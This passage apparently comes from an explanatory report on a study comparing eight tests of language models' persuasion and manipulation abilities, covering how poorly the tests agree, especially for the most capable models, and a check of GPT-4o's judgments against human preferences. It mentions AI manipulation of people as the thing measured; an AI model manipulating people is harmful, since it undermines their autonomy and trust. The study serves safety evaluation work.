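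The kind of task probably mattered too. The five tests of open, reasoned persuasion correlated with one another at 0.56 on average, while the three tests of manipulation averaged only 0.03. Part of the first group's agreement came from general ability, because most of those tests favoured the more capable models. Eight tests are too few to be confident about this division, and none of the groupings the researchers tried was statistically significant after they corrected for the number tried.

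The tests' results agreed least for the most capable models. The average correlation was 0.35 among the ten smaller models that the researchers ran themselves and 0.00 among the five most advanced ones. Safety assessments usually cover advanced models, so their conclusions could depend heavily on which test the developer chose.

No people took part in the comparison, so it can't show which test best predicts attitude change. When the researchers checked GPT-4o's verdicts on the justifications against 211 existing human judgments, 77% matched. But the people who made those judgments had only said which justification they found more persuasive. The check therefore shows that GPT-4o can predict people's preferences, but not that the justifications it picks would change more minds.
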